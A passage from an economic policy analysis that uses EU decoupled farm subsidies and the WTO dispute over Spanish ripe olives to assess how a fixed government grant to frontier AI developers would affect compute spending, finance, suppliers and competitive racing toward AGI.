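The EU's records from 2000 to 2002 stayed in use long after the farms they described had changed. Where governments issued new entitlements in 2015, a farmer who expected the change had a reason to hold more eligible land that year, but no reason to grow more on it. Similarly, a new grant based on the data centres an AI company owned would encourage companies to build them, whether or not they trained larger models.

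Convergence is the EU's term for making entitlement values more equal. Under the minimum rule, a payment per hectare that was below 90% of the average rose by a third of the gap to that 90% level over five years. If the average was €100, a farm receiving €60 was €30 below the 90% level, so its payment rose by €10, to €70. The money came from farms with above-average payments.

Convergence weakens the link between a farm's payment and its history, and so reduces the reward for building up a record. If every farm eventually receives the average rate, a farmer who keeps more cattle in the hope of a higher rate gains nothing. An AI grant that moved towards an equal sum for each eligible company would likewise remove the reward for extra compute. But if the government also reopened the list of eligible companies, a smaller company would have a reason to train one model large enough to qualify.

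Spain kept more of the old differences than most countries did. It divided its farmland into 50 regions by type of farming and productivity, whereas most countries that used regions chose two or three, according to Kitamura (北村) in *米国―スペイン産完熟オリーブに対するAD及び相殺関税（パネル）（DS577）*, a Japanese commentary on a trade dispute over Spanish olives. Average payments in the Spanish regions ranged from €60 to €1,430 per hectare, and payments converged only within each region. Land that had earned large subsidies therefore continued to earn them, and American olive companies objected.

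### Are payments for past olives still support for olives?

A government that keeps its reference period closed avoids the problem of expectations, but its payments remain tied to a past activity. Under the WTO's Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures (the SCM Agreement), a country can offset a foreign subsidy with an import duty, called a countervailing duty, if the subsidised goods harm its own producers. The subsidy must also be "specific", meaning that it favours certain companies or industries. It is specific in law (*de jure*) if the rules expressly limit access to it, and specific in fact (*de facto*) if, for example, one industry receives a disproportionate share.

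Spanish olive growers used to receive EU aid based on how much they produced. From 1998 the rate was 132.25 ecus (the EU's currency unit before the euro) per 100 kilograms of olive oil, and Spain used part of the money for table olives. The Single Payment Scheme turned this aid into entitlements based on the payments of 1999 to 2002. The value of those entitlements then helped to set the payments made from 2015. In 2018 the US commerce department concluded that the newer payments were still subsidies for olives and put countervailing duties of 7.52% to 27.02% on ripe olives from Spain, in addition to duties for selling at unfairly low prices.

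The EU brought a case at the WTO in January 2019. It argued that the newer payments were open to farmers in general, that no one had to grow olives to receive them, and that farmers could buy, rent or inherit entitlements. The Office of the US Trade Representative replied in its *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2021) that the old olive scheme remained central to the new ones, because past olive production determined part of what each farmer received. It argued that removing the duty to produce did not make the subsidy general, since the money still went to an identifiable group. It also argued that the WTO's conditions for decoupled farm payments were irrelevant to whether a subsidy was specific.

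The panel ruled in November 2021. Kitamura's summary shows that it accepted much of the American legal theory but rejected the way the commerce department had applied it:

- A formula for the amount of a subsidy can make the subsidy specific in law, even if the rules on eligibility don't name an industry. The SCM Agreement refers to both eligibility and amount when it describes neutral criteria, so an investigator can consider both.
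- An investigator can also consider an earlier subsidy scheme when it examines the present one.
- The commerce department had not properly considered the features that separated the new payments from the old. Farmers who had never grown olives could acquire the entitlements, and farmers who stopped growing olives could keep them. New farmers could receive entitlements based on the regional average.
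- The department had also misunderstood some of the calculations, including the purpose of a regional rate.

The panel therefore found that the United States had not justified its conclusion, but it left open the possibility that a payment based on past crop support could be specific. It also rejected the EU's argument that the department had ignored convergence, because the department had noted that large differences would remain. Kitamura expected that the United States could still defend a finding of specificity if it focused on how Spain had divided the money among its regions.

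American courts were examining the same question. According to a later document from the US Department of Commerce, the US Court of International Trade sent the department's finding of specificity in law back for reconsideration in January 2020. The department eventually replaced it with a finding of specificity in fact, relying on one of four tests in American law, which asks whether an industry receives a disproportionately large amount of the subsidy. The department reported that the subsidy rates did not change. The EU did not challenge specificity again when it returned to the WTO.

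Before the 2021 ruling, Matthews argued in CAP Reform's *The looming EU-US WTO Spanish ripe olives dispute* that the United States objected to the link with past payments, not to decoupling itself. The ruling supports that reading. A flat rate for every hectare in the EU would have been much harder to describe as a subsidy for olives, but it would have abandoned the historical base.

### How much of the subsidy reached the exporters?

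The subsidy went to farmers who grew raw olives, but the United States taxed processed olives, so it had to establish how much of the subsidy passed through to the processors. Section 771B of the US Tariff Act of 1930 requires the commerce department to attribute the whole subsidy to the processed product if demand for the raw product depends substantially on demand for the processed product and processing adds only limited value.

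The 2021 panel found that this law itself broke WTO rules, because it left out other facts that could affect how much of the subsidy processors received. Kitamura adds that the type of subsidy is one of these facts. A payment of €5 per tonne lowers the cost of selling another tonne, so competition may push growers to cut their prices. A fixed yearly sum does not lower that cost, so growers have less reason to pass it on. If the EU's payments were decoupled, processors probably gained less from them than the American calculation assumed.

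The department then reinterpreted the law without changing its text and again attributed the full subsidy to the processors. It calculated that 55.28% of the relevant olives became table olives and treated this as evidence of substantial dependence. In a second panel report in February 2024, WTO's *United States* (2024), the panel did not accept that the calculation took account of anything beyond the law's original first condition, and it found that the United States had still not complied. Spain's exports of ripe olives to the United States fell from $67 million in 2017 to $20 million in 2022, according to CDE Almería's *EU wins WTO compliance action against US in ripe olives dispute*.

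On 29 October 2025, an arbitrator ruled that the EU could recover up to $13.64 million a year through its own trade measures. Kanth (2025), in *WTO*, reports that the EU had asked for about $30 million a year, while the United States argued that a correct analysis would still find full pass-through and therefore no loss. The arbitrator rejected both calculations and used a pass-through rate of 0% instead. It used this rate only to calculate the loss, so the rate is not evidence that growers kept the whole subsidy.

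WTO members authorised the EU's countermeasures on 19 December 2025 (WTO, 2025), almost seven years after the EU's complaint. That is longer than the five-year grant in the AI example would last. The United States objected that the countermeasures should apply only on Spain's behalf, and the dispute remained unresolved. Enforcement has also become harder because the United States has blocked new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals, for more than six years. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reports that it did so for the hundredth time in 2026.

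### Payments tied to past cotton planting

An earlier case concerned the United States' own decoupled payments. Brazil complained that US subsidies had encouraged cotton exports and lowered the world price. Many farmers received the subsidies because they, or earlier users of their land, had planted cotton in the reference period.

The panel found that payments tied to current prices had significantly suppressed the world cotton price from 1999 to 2002, and the Appellate Body agreed. CAP Reform explains that the panel left direct payments, which did not depend on current prices, out of this finding because Brazil had not shown a strong enough connection between them and farmers' decisions to plant cotton. The panel judged only the evidence in that dispute, so its decision does not show that decoupled payments can never affect prices.

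The direct payments had a fixed reference period but still failed the WTO's green-box test. Farmers could lose some or all of the money if they grew fruit, vegetables or wild rice on their base land. The Appellate Body ruled in 2005 that the payment amount therefore depended on the type of current production, which condition (b) of the WTO's rules on decoupled income support prohibits.

### Which subsidy rules would apply to an AI grant?

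The green box belongs to the Agreement on Agriculture, so it could not protect an AI grant. The SCM Agreement would apply instead, to the extent that the grant affected trade in goods. Under that agreement, a cash grant counts as a subsidy because it is a financial contribution from a government that benefits the recipient. The agreement bans subsidies that depend on exports or on using domestic goods, such as locally made chips. Other specific subsidies are allowed, but countries can act against them if they cause harm. An exemption for some research subsidies expired at the end of 1999.

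A grant limited to companies that trained a large model between 2023 and 2025 would almost certainly be specific, and the comparison with Spain's olives shows why.

| | Payments to Spanish olive growers | Hypothetical AI grant |
|---|---|---|
| What determines the amount | Partly past olive support | Past training compute |
| Can newcomers qualify? | Yes, through a reserve or by acquiring entitlements | No |
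| Can a recipient leave the industry and keep the money? | Yes | Yes |

Letting recipients leave AI would not help much, because the rules would still restrict the grant to a named group from the start. An investigator would not need to trace it back through two earlier schemes, as the commerce department did for olives. Opening the grant to newcomers would make it less specific, but it would also give companies a reason to become eligible.

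To impose a duty, another country would have to show both that the grant was specific and that subsidised imports had injured its own industry. The SCM Agreement provides for duties on goods, such as servers or robots, but not on services, and governments generally treat access to models over the internet, which is what most AI developers sell, as a service. If the grant went to a chipmaker and another country imposed a duty on servers containing its chips, investigators would face the same pass-through problem as with olives.

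The WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services commits members to negotiate rules on subsidies, but they have not agreed any. A government that has committed to treating foreign service suppliers equally could still break that commitment by paying only domestic companies, unless it had reserved the right to do so. Without subsidy rules, a grant could distort competition in AI services and leave other countries with no obvious remedy at the WTO.

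Article 107 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers services as well as goods, restricts aid from a member country's resources that favours particular companies, distorts or threatens to distort competition, and affects trade within the EU. EU law exempts the farm payments from these rules, but a French or German grant to an AI developer would normally fall under them. The government would have to notify the European Commission and wait for approval before paying, unless an exemption applied. The general exemption for small amounts is limited to €300,000 per company over three years, which would be far too low for such a grant.

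It would be difficult to get the Commission's approval for a perfectly decoupled grant. The Commission usually requires aid to have an "incentive effect", meaning that it leads the company to do something useful that it would not otherwise have done, and a perfectly decoupled grant does not change the company's decisions. A government could make approval easier by paying for a specific project, but the subsidy would then be coupled.

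The state-aid rules do not apply to money that EU institutions award directly from the EU budget, or to grants from governments outside the EU. Since 2023, however, the Foreign Subsidies Regulation has allowed the Commission to investigate foreign subsidies that distort competition within the EU, including in services. The Commission could therefore investigate a US grant to an American developer if the company used the money to buy a European rival or bid for a public contract, even if the size of the grant depended entirely on compute the company had used years earlier.

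## Which farm findings would carry over to a frontier AI developer?

### The starting point

Much of the change economists recorded on EU farms after 2005 reflects the loss of the old coupled subsidies. An AI developer that receives a new grant loses no such subsidy, so any fall in farm output after the reform doesn't suggest that the developer would train less. At best, the grant would leave its scaling unchanged.

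The reform would be a closer guide if a government replaced an existing AI subsidy with a fixed sum. Tax credits for research and deductions for data centres resemble the EU's old payments per hectare, because a company has to spend money on a particular input to receive them. Discounted computing time works similarly. The farm prices guaranteed before 1992 would correspond to a government promise to buy AI services at a set price, however much the company sold.

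A government might instead add the grant and keep the credits, and the two could reinforce each other. Suppose Congress extended the 35% credit for chip factories to data centres, as OpenAI asked. A company short of cash could then use a $100 million grant to build a data centre worth about $154 million, because it would pay only 65% of the price (provided a lender advanced the credit). EU farmers also receive a mixture of support. According to the OECD, the most distorting and potentially most environmentally harmful forms still make up 23.1% of what producers receive.

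The farm findings most relevant to a new grant concern what a fixed payment adds. They include the small wealth effects in the Italian simulations, the Irish evidence on borrowing, and the plans of Lithuanian and Slovak farmers who had received much less support before 2004.

### What counts as output?

Economists measure farm output in tonnes or animals. An AI developer's output could mean the compute it uses, the capability of its models or its sales, and a grant could affect each of these differently.

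Company accounts show sales revenue, but revenue depends on both quantity and price. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Price cuts and contractual discounts reduced the increase by about $600 million. Without them, the same usage would have raised revenue by about 52% instead of 47%.

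Spending on compute has a similar problem. Anthropic told investors that compute bought under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts, so two companies that each spend $1 billion may get very different amounts. Counting computing operations avoids this, but the total includes the compute that serves customers. Suppose a company uses 60 units of compute to serve customers and 40 for training and research. If a grant lets it give up some sales and move 10 units to training, its total compute stays at 100, but its training and research compute rises by 25%.

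Capability is closest to what worries people about scaling. It depends on how efficiently researchers use compute as well as how much they use. If the same company spent its grant on researchers who made training 10% more efficient, its 40 units would do the work of 44, but the count of operations would stay the same. Capability is also harder to measure, since a model that scores 10% higher on a test is not 10% more capable in any clear sense.

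The best measure depends on the purpose. In a trade dispute like the one over Spanish olives, sales matter most. To learn whether a grant speeds up scaling, a government would do best to count the computing operations used for training and research, and check the result against capability tests. The comparisons below mostly rely on total spending, which is a rough substitute.

### The size of the payment

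*Supporting European farmers' incomes through Common Agricultural Policy direct aids* (Chatellier and Guyomard, 2023) reports that direct aid equalled 58% of EU farms' income and 16% of the value of their output from 2016 to 2019. About 64% of this aid was decoupled, so decoupled payments equalled roughly 37% of income and 10% of the value of output. Direct aid equalled 6% of income on horticultural farms, 56% on dairy farms and 127% on beef farms, which on average would have lost money without it.

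The European Commission's *A fairer and better targeted income support for farmers* (2025) gives a much lower figure, 19% of farmers' income in 2023. The figures differ partly because the sources define income differently and because Chatellier and Guyomard also include aid from the CAP's second pillar.

Suppose a government paid a single frontier developer $5 billion a year, five times the whole pool in the hypothetical design. The table compares one year's payment with Anthropic's finances and with the capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX planned for 2026.

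| | Amount | $5 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, times four | $68 billion | 7.4% |
| Anthropic's commitments due within 12 months | $70 billion | 7.1% |
| Anthropic's cash, short-term investments and credit line, 30 September | $146.6 billion | 3.4% |
| Anthropic's total spending commitments | $895.4 billion | 0.6% |
| Planned 2026 capital spending, five companies | up to $828 billion | 0.6% |
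| Anthropic's value at its share sale | about $1.5 trillion | 0.3% |

The figure for commitments due within a year comes from Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), and the capital spending figure comes from Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026). The valuation comes from Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The total for commitments is probably too low, because it excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

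The grant equals 7% of sales, not far below the 10% for farm payments. But the 7% assumes that Anthropic receives the whole $5 billion, and the share would soon be much smaller because Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half in a single quarter. If it received 30% of the money, in line with its share of past compute, the figure would be about 2%. The sum is even smaller relative to the largest companies' spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter. At that rate, they would spend $5 billion in a little over two days.

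Payments as a share of income are less useful for this comparison. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, so the share would be very large in the second quarter and meaningless in the third. A payment's effect on decisions depends more on what the recipient could have done without it than on its share of income.

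### Is the developer short of finance?

A fixed payment raises investment on a farm that cannot borrow enough. Anthropic does not seem to face that constraint. It had $146.6 billion of liquidity and was about to sell shares to the public for the first time. *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range at $70 to $78 as Roadshow Begins* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company planned to sell about 801 million shares of its own. At the final price of $83, those shares would bring in about $66.5 billion before fees. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus, notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

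Access to finance is rarely all or nothing, though. Of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's total, all but Microsoft had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning they spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. This shows that they can raise outside money, but also that they must fund further investment from lenders, shareholders or savings. If lenders charge more as a company borrows more, a grant replaces the most expensive borrowing.

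A hypothetical company spends $70 billion a year on compute, and its interest rate rises by 0.1 percentage points for each additional $10 billion it borrows. With a $5 billion grant, it borrows $5 billion less, so its rate falls by 0.05 points. If a one-point fall would raise its compute spending by 5%, the grant raises that spending by 0.25%, or $175 million, which is about 3.5 cents per grant dollar. A company that cannot borrow at all, and has worthwhile projects waiting, would spend the whole dollar on extra compute.

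Investors' attitudes can also change quickly. Anthropic set its IPO price range during a fall in AI shares, and the top of the range valued it at $1.4 trillion, well below the $2 trillion that some had suggested weeks earlier (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*). It eventually sold its shares above the range. If markets closed to AI companies for a year or two, a guaranteed payment would be worth more to them, as it may have been to Irish farmers after the financial crisis.

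### What happens when companies receive research grants?

Studies of companies are better evidence about smaller developers than studies of farms. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) examined the department's grants under the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme. Companies with fewer than 500 employees compete for a Phase 1 award, worth up to $150,000 in 2013. Winners can then apply for a Phase 2 award of up to $1 million.

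Howell used data on more than 4,500 companies that applied between 1995 and 2013. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing the number of awards, which a separate office decided. A company that just missed an award was therefore much like one that just won, so the grant probably caused any later difference between them. Each Phase 2 competition had too few applicants for this method, so Howell compared Phase 2 winners and losers without adjusting for rank. If the winners were better companies to begin with, this comparison makes the larger Phase 2 grant look more effective than it was.

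| Effect of winning | Phase 1, up to $150,000 | Phase 2, up to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, weighted by later citations | about +250% | about +100% |
| Employees | +19% | not significant |
| Payroll | +29% | not significant |
| Revenue | +15% | not significant |
| Average wage | +11% | not significant |

The larger grant did less than the Phase 1 grant, and its effect on patents was no longer significant when Howell included companies that had won before. The Phase 1 effects were strongest for young companies, and each previous award reduced the effect on patents by 20%. *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) also found stronger effects where companies were shorter of finance. A Phase 1 award roughly doubled a company's chance of attracting venture capital. An earlier version of the paper, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), reported a rise from 10% to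 19%.

Howell thinks it unlikely that awards help mainly because investors take them as a sign that government experts think well of the company, and newer European evidence supports this. Santoleri et al. studied an EU grant scheme for small companies that follows the American model. Some applicants received only a "quality stamp" and no money, and their performance did not improve. The benefits came from the funding, and the pattern of results was consistent with companies having been short of finance.

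These findings match the Irish evidence that the farm payment eased credit constraints most on the farms where they were tightest. They also suggest why a leading AI developer would respond less. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER review of this research, Howell concludes that awards seem to crowd out private investment among larger companies that win many of them. Such a company spends the public money and raises that much less from investors, so its research hardly changes.

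SBIR awards differ from a decoupled grant because a company must propose a project to win one, and must show progress on it to qualify for Phase 2. Some of the Phase 1 effect may therefore come from the incentive to qualify for Phase 2 and not from the cash. But evidence from the US Air Force's programme suggests that looser terms need not weaken the effect. From 2018 the Air Force ran conventional competitions on narrow topics alongside "open" ones, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. Winning an open award made the military more likely to adopt a company's technology, made the company more likely to attract venture capital, and led to more patents. Winning a conventional award had no measurable effect. This was partly because open competitions attracted younger companies with fewer defence contracts, but open awards also did better among companies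 that entered both kinds.

A grant without conditions may therefore still change a cash-limited company's research, and removing the conditions may even make the money more productive. Other companies can respond too. Cohen et al. (2026) point to evidence that the Energy Department's awards stimulate complementary innovation elsewhere, which a study of only the winners would miss.

Smaller AI companies and national developers, which governments support partly to avoid depending on foreign models, fall between these energy start-ups and Anthropic. Many need far more than $150,000 to train a competitive model, so the SBIR percentages cannot be applied to them directly. The mechanism still applies, because such a developer, like the cash-short producer in the first worked example, would spend a grant on compute it already wanted.

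The hypothetical grant would send little money to companies that have trouble raising it, because it divides the pool according to past training compute. Most of the money would go to the companies that scaled furthest in the reference period, which are generally the best financed and would respond least to the grant. The exception would be a company that qualified in those years and has since lost its investors' confidence. It would still be paid according to its earlier size, although it could no longer raise money as easily.

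### Do investors bear risk as a farm household does?

In the earlier example of a cautious farmer, a payment worth 5% of the farmer's wealth increased the area sown by 5%. Anthropic is worth about $1.5 trillion, so if it made decisions the same way, $5 billion would increase its scaling by about a third of 1%. A promise of $5 billion a year for ten years is worth about $39 billion at 5% interest, or 2.6% of the company's value.

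These percentages are probably too high for a frontier AI developer, because a farm household has much of its wealth in one business. Most shareholders of a large listed company own many other shares and can sell, so a failure that would ruin a farmer would cost them a small part of their savings. They have less reason to oppose a risky but profitable project, so a fixed grant would reduce their caution by less.

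Anthropic carries a great deal of risk because it must pay for its compute even if demand falls, while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The people who decide how much risk to take may also be less diversified than the shareholders. Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep running the company through a special class of share, and founders often hold much of their wealth in the company they started. The wealth effect on them could therefore resemble the effect on a farmer, although $5 billion would add little to what they already control.

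Howell's review also describes research on tax credits for angel investors, who put their own money into very young companies. The credits increased the number of these investments by about 18% but did not appear to produce more high-tech companies or jobs. Professional investors responded less when returns depended on a few extreme successes, and one told the researchers, "I'm more focused on the big win than offsetting a loss." Investors in frontier AI are often betting on a very large payoff, so modest subsidies, whether coupled or decoupled, may have little effect on their decisions.

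A grant could also make a company more cautious if it is close to bankruptcy. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so the owners of such a company may prefer a long shot, because creditors bear most of the loss if it fails. A guaranteed income gives those owners something to lose. Farmers who could lose their own land have less reason to gamble in this way.

### Would the grant keep a loss-making developer open?

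Some Irish farms still depend on the payment to cover their losses. In 2024 the average payment was €21,431, and cattle-rearing and sheep farms lost money on average before payments, according to Agriland's *National Farm Survey*.

Neither Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter nor its net loss of $23.3 billion threatened to close the company, so a grant of $5 billion a year could not have saved it. The grant would have provided $1.25 billion a quarter, turning the operating loss into a profit of about $680 million. But that loss included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a scheme that matches employees' donations, and Nolan reports that the business was profitable without those charges and share-based pay. The net loss came mostly from an accounting adjustment as the company's convertible notes rose in value.

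A weaker developer might be choosing between closing and continuing. The grant's effect then depends on why the developer lacks money. Suppose two developers each need $200 million to continue another year, and each has a chance of becoming worth $2 billion. Developer A's chance is 20%, so continuing is worth $400 million on average, but investors can't verify this and won't invest. Developer B's chance is 5%, so continuing is worth $100 million on average, and investors are right to refuse.

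If the government pays each company $200 million, Developer A continues, but Developer B's owners do better by closing and keeping the money, because the grant has no equivalent of the EU's duty to keep land in good condition.

Developer B may continue anyway if its managers control the money and care about more than profit. Irish farmers accepted losses because they valued farming, and people who run AI companies may value their work too. In the video that accompanied Anthropic's share sale, chief executive Dario Amodei spoke of creating "an age of miracles", according to Inquisitr, though he also stressed the need to run a viable business. Shareholders can replace managers who spend unprofitably, but have less power where founders hold most of the votes. The farm finding therefore carries over best to a small developer with committed founders and few outside owners.

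### Would chipmakers and cloud providers take the money?

Landowners captured part of the farm payment because farmers needed land to claim it. Developers would not need chips to claim the hypothetical grant, so chipmakers and cloud providers would gain only if the grant led developers to buy more compute and so pushed up its price.

How much they would gain depends on how easily they can supply more. If the amount of compute supplied rises by e% for each 1% rise in its price, then out of each additional dollar that buyers spend,

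share that buys more compute = e / (1 + e),

and the remainder pays for higher prices.

| | Response of supply to a 1% price rise (e) | Buys more | Pays higher prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland, fixed in area | 0% | 0 cents | 100 cents |
| Compute over a few months (assumed) | 0.2% | 17 cents | 83 cents |
| Compute over several years (assumed) | 3% | 75 cents | 25 cents |

The values for compute are only illustrations, but there is evidence that its supply responds much more in the long run than in the short run. Anthropic's high short-term compute costs are consistent with scarce capacity, and Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Meanwhile, the four large cloud companies increased their capital spending by 84% in a year, far faster than any government could expand its farmland. Some of the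 increase may reflect higher prices for chips and buildings, so the amount of compute probably grew at a different rate, but supply is clearly expanding.

Compute suppliers would capture most of any additional spending at first, and less as they built more capacity. In Ireland, by contrast, landowners' capture of farm payments grew over time because rents took years to rise fully. High compute prices would limit the grant's effect on scaling only in the first year or two. During that time, other buyers, such as universities and start-ups, would pay the higher prices without receiving the grant.

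Market power complicates applying the farm findings to a frontier AI developer. Chatellier and Guyomard point out that the simulations favouring decoupled farm payments assume perfect competition, in which no buyer or seller can influence prices. Anthropic gets most of its compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These suppliers also compete with Anthropic, own part of it and buy its models, and Anthropic warned investors that they might use what they learn about its compute needs (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

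A supplier can charge a grant recipient more only if the recipient is willing to pay more. A fixed grant does not make compute more valuable to a company that already buys as much as it finds profitable. It does increase what a cash-limited company can afford, so a supplier with few competitors could raise that company's price and take part of the grant. Long contracts give the leading developers some protection. Anthropic's agreements include $417 billion of compute on terms of one to 20 years. They also settled much of the company's compute for the next few years before any grant could affect it.

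Suppliers who own shares in the developer would also gain as shareholders if the grant leaves scaling unchanged, because the money then belongs to the shareholders. With the developer valued at $1.5 trillion, or $83 a share, a single payment of $5 billion is worth about 28 cents per share. This is closer to what happened to farmland prices in Bavaria, where buyers paid in advance for the subsidy they expected.

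### Would staff take it?

Farm studies of labour are mostly about how farmers divide their own time between the farm and other jobs, which has no close counterpart in a company. Evidence on wages is more useful. *Do Cash Windfalls Affect Wages?* (Howell and Brown, 2023) compared employees' pay at small companies that narrowly won research grants with pay at those that narrowly lost. A grant immediately raised average annual earnings by 2.9%. Only people who already worked at the company benefited, and those who had been there longest gained most.

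Howell and Brown explain this as delayed pay. Employees of a company that is short of cash accept low wages at first, in effect lending it money, and the company pays them back when it can. They also found that the grant affected the company's growth, so staff did not get all of the benefit. IZA, a labour economics institute, reports that they think large companies with easy access to finance would probably react quite differently.

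At a large developer, staff who own shares would gain as other shareholders do. Wages would rise only if the company used the grant to compete for more researchers. Experienced AI researchers take years to train, so their supply, like that of farmland, is harder to expand than the supply of chips, and much of the extra spending could go into higher pay. Some of it would still draw researchers from universities or other industries, which could raise capability without more compute.

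### Expectations about a new reference period

Wealth and credit matter less as the recipient becomes richer, but the incentive from a possible new reference period does not.

Suppose the government pays $5 billion a year for five years, and companies see a 30% chance that it will then pay the same amount for another five years, based on their current spending. If eligible spending totals $828 billion, the expected return would be about 0.9 cents per dollar spent, or 0.7 cents for a company that accounts for a quarter of the spending.

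A subsidy of 0.7 cents per dollar could raise spending by more than the grant itself. If each of four equally large companies spent 0.7% more in response, they would together spend about $5.6 billion more in that year. This assumes that a 1% cut in the cost of compute raises spending on it by 1%, and it ignores discounting. Contracts and late deliveries would also slow the companies' response. Still, the farm evidence on rebasing probably carries over better than the evidence on any other channel, because the effect of rebasing depends on the terms of the scheme and hardly at all on the recipient's wealth.

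## What changes when the recipients are racing each other?

Wealth, credit and expectations all work through one recipient's own decisions. For farms, ignoring how other recipients react does little harm. Suppose farmers supply a market with 100 million tonnes of wheat a year at €200 a tonne, and a 1% rise in supply lowers the price by 2%. If one farm uses its payment to grow another 100 tonnes, the price falls by 0.04 cents a tonne, which is too little to give any neighbour a reason to respond.

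If thousands of farms expand at once, the price falls noticeably and other farmers grow less, which offsets part of a subsidy's effect on total output. In Renwick and colleagues' simulation, beef subsidies in some countries kept herds smaller in others in this way. Neighbours compete for the same fields, but a farmer who loses a field still sells every tonne at the market price.

An AI developer's income depends much more on how its models compare with its rivals'. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, describe several advantages of moving first. Users generate data that improves the product, a company with better internal models can build the next model faster, and customers find it costly to switch once they have built a system into their work. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every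 competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but added that this would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from this exchange and model firms whose profits rise with their own technology and fall with a rival's.

### A contest for a prize of 100

Two firms compete for a prize of 100, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of their total spending. If the first spends a and the second spends b, the first firm's expected profit is

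100 × a/(a + b) − a.

Another unit of spending raises the first firm's expected winnings by 100b/(a + b)² and costs 1. The gain equals the cost when a = 10√b − b, which is the first firm's best reply to b. The second firm's best reply has the same form, and only when each spends 25 can neither gain by changing its spending alone. Each then wins half the time and expects a profit of 25.

A fixed grant does not depend on spending, so both firms still spend 25. The result changes if the second firm has only 10 and cannot borrow. The first firm then does best to spend only 10√10 − 10 ≈ 21.6. The second firm would gain from spending more, because the next unit it spent would bring in about 2.2, but it has no money left. A grant of 15 lets it spend 25, and the first firm responds by spending 25 too.

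| | First firm spends | Second firm spends | Total | Second firm's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both have enough money, with or without grants | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| Second firm has only 10 | 21.6 | 10 | 31.6 | 32% |
| Second firm has 10 and a grant of 15 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% |

Total spending rises by 18.4, more than the government's grant of 15, because the first firm adds 3.4 of its own money to keep up. The two firms' combined profit falls from 68.4 to 65, even counting the grant as income.

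The hypothetical AI grant would have a smaller effect because it divides the pool according to past compute. If past compute matched the spending in the second row, the cash-limited firm would receive 4.7 of the 15. It would spend 14.7, the first firm would spend 23.7, and the total would rise by 6.8. The first firm's share of the grant would go to its shareholders.

These numbers depend on the rule for choosing the winner. Under this rule, the leader spends more as its rival's spending rises towards 25, but less as that spending rises further. If a government required the rival to spend 49, the other firm would cut its spending to 21. If each firm's chance of winning depended on the square of its spending, a small lead would count for more, and two firms with enough money would each spend 50 and expect no profit.

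### Larger budgets and the risk of catastrophe

Firms racing to build a dangerous technology decide how much care to take as well as how much to spend. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which reduces the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays AGI. Firms place a very high value on being first, and a catastrophe harms all of them, whichever firm causes it.

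If more firms share the same total resources, each devotes a larger share of its own to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe. Beyond a critical number of firms, the arrival of AGI has a negative expected value for each of them, yet they keep racing. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that this is because a firm that drops out still suffers any catastrophe the others cause, so it may as well try to win.

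Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward. Below the critical number of firms it also reduces the risk of catastrophe, but above that number it increases the risk. A simple illustration, with invented numbers and not taken from the paper, shows how the effect can change sign:

- The chance of catastrophe equals the share of its budget that the winning firm spends on speed. A firm that spends a quarter of its budget on speed runs a 25% risk.
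- A safe win is worth 100 to the winner, and a catastrophe costs every firm 100.
- A firm that spent its whole budget on speed would reach AGI after ten years on average with a small budget, or after one year with a budget ten times as large.
- Firms discount the future at 10% a year.

The table shows the outcome when no firm can gain by changing its own split.

| Number of firms | Risk, small budgets | Risk, large budgets | Average wait, small budgets | Average wait, large budgets | Value of AGI's arrival to each firm, large budgets |
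|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.9% | 21.4% | 21 years | 2.3 years | +18 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 13 years | 1.3 years | 0 |
| 6 | 27.4% | 29.1% | 6 years | 0.6 years | −17 |

Arrival always comes sooner because firms with larger budgets spend more on speed, even when it takes a smaller share of the budget. With two firms, the share falls by 2.5 percentage points, but the amount rises about ninefold.

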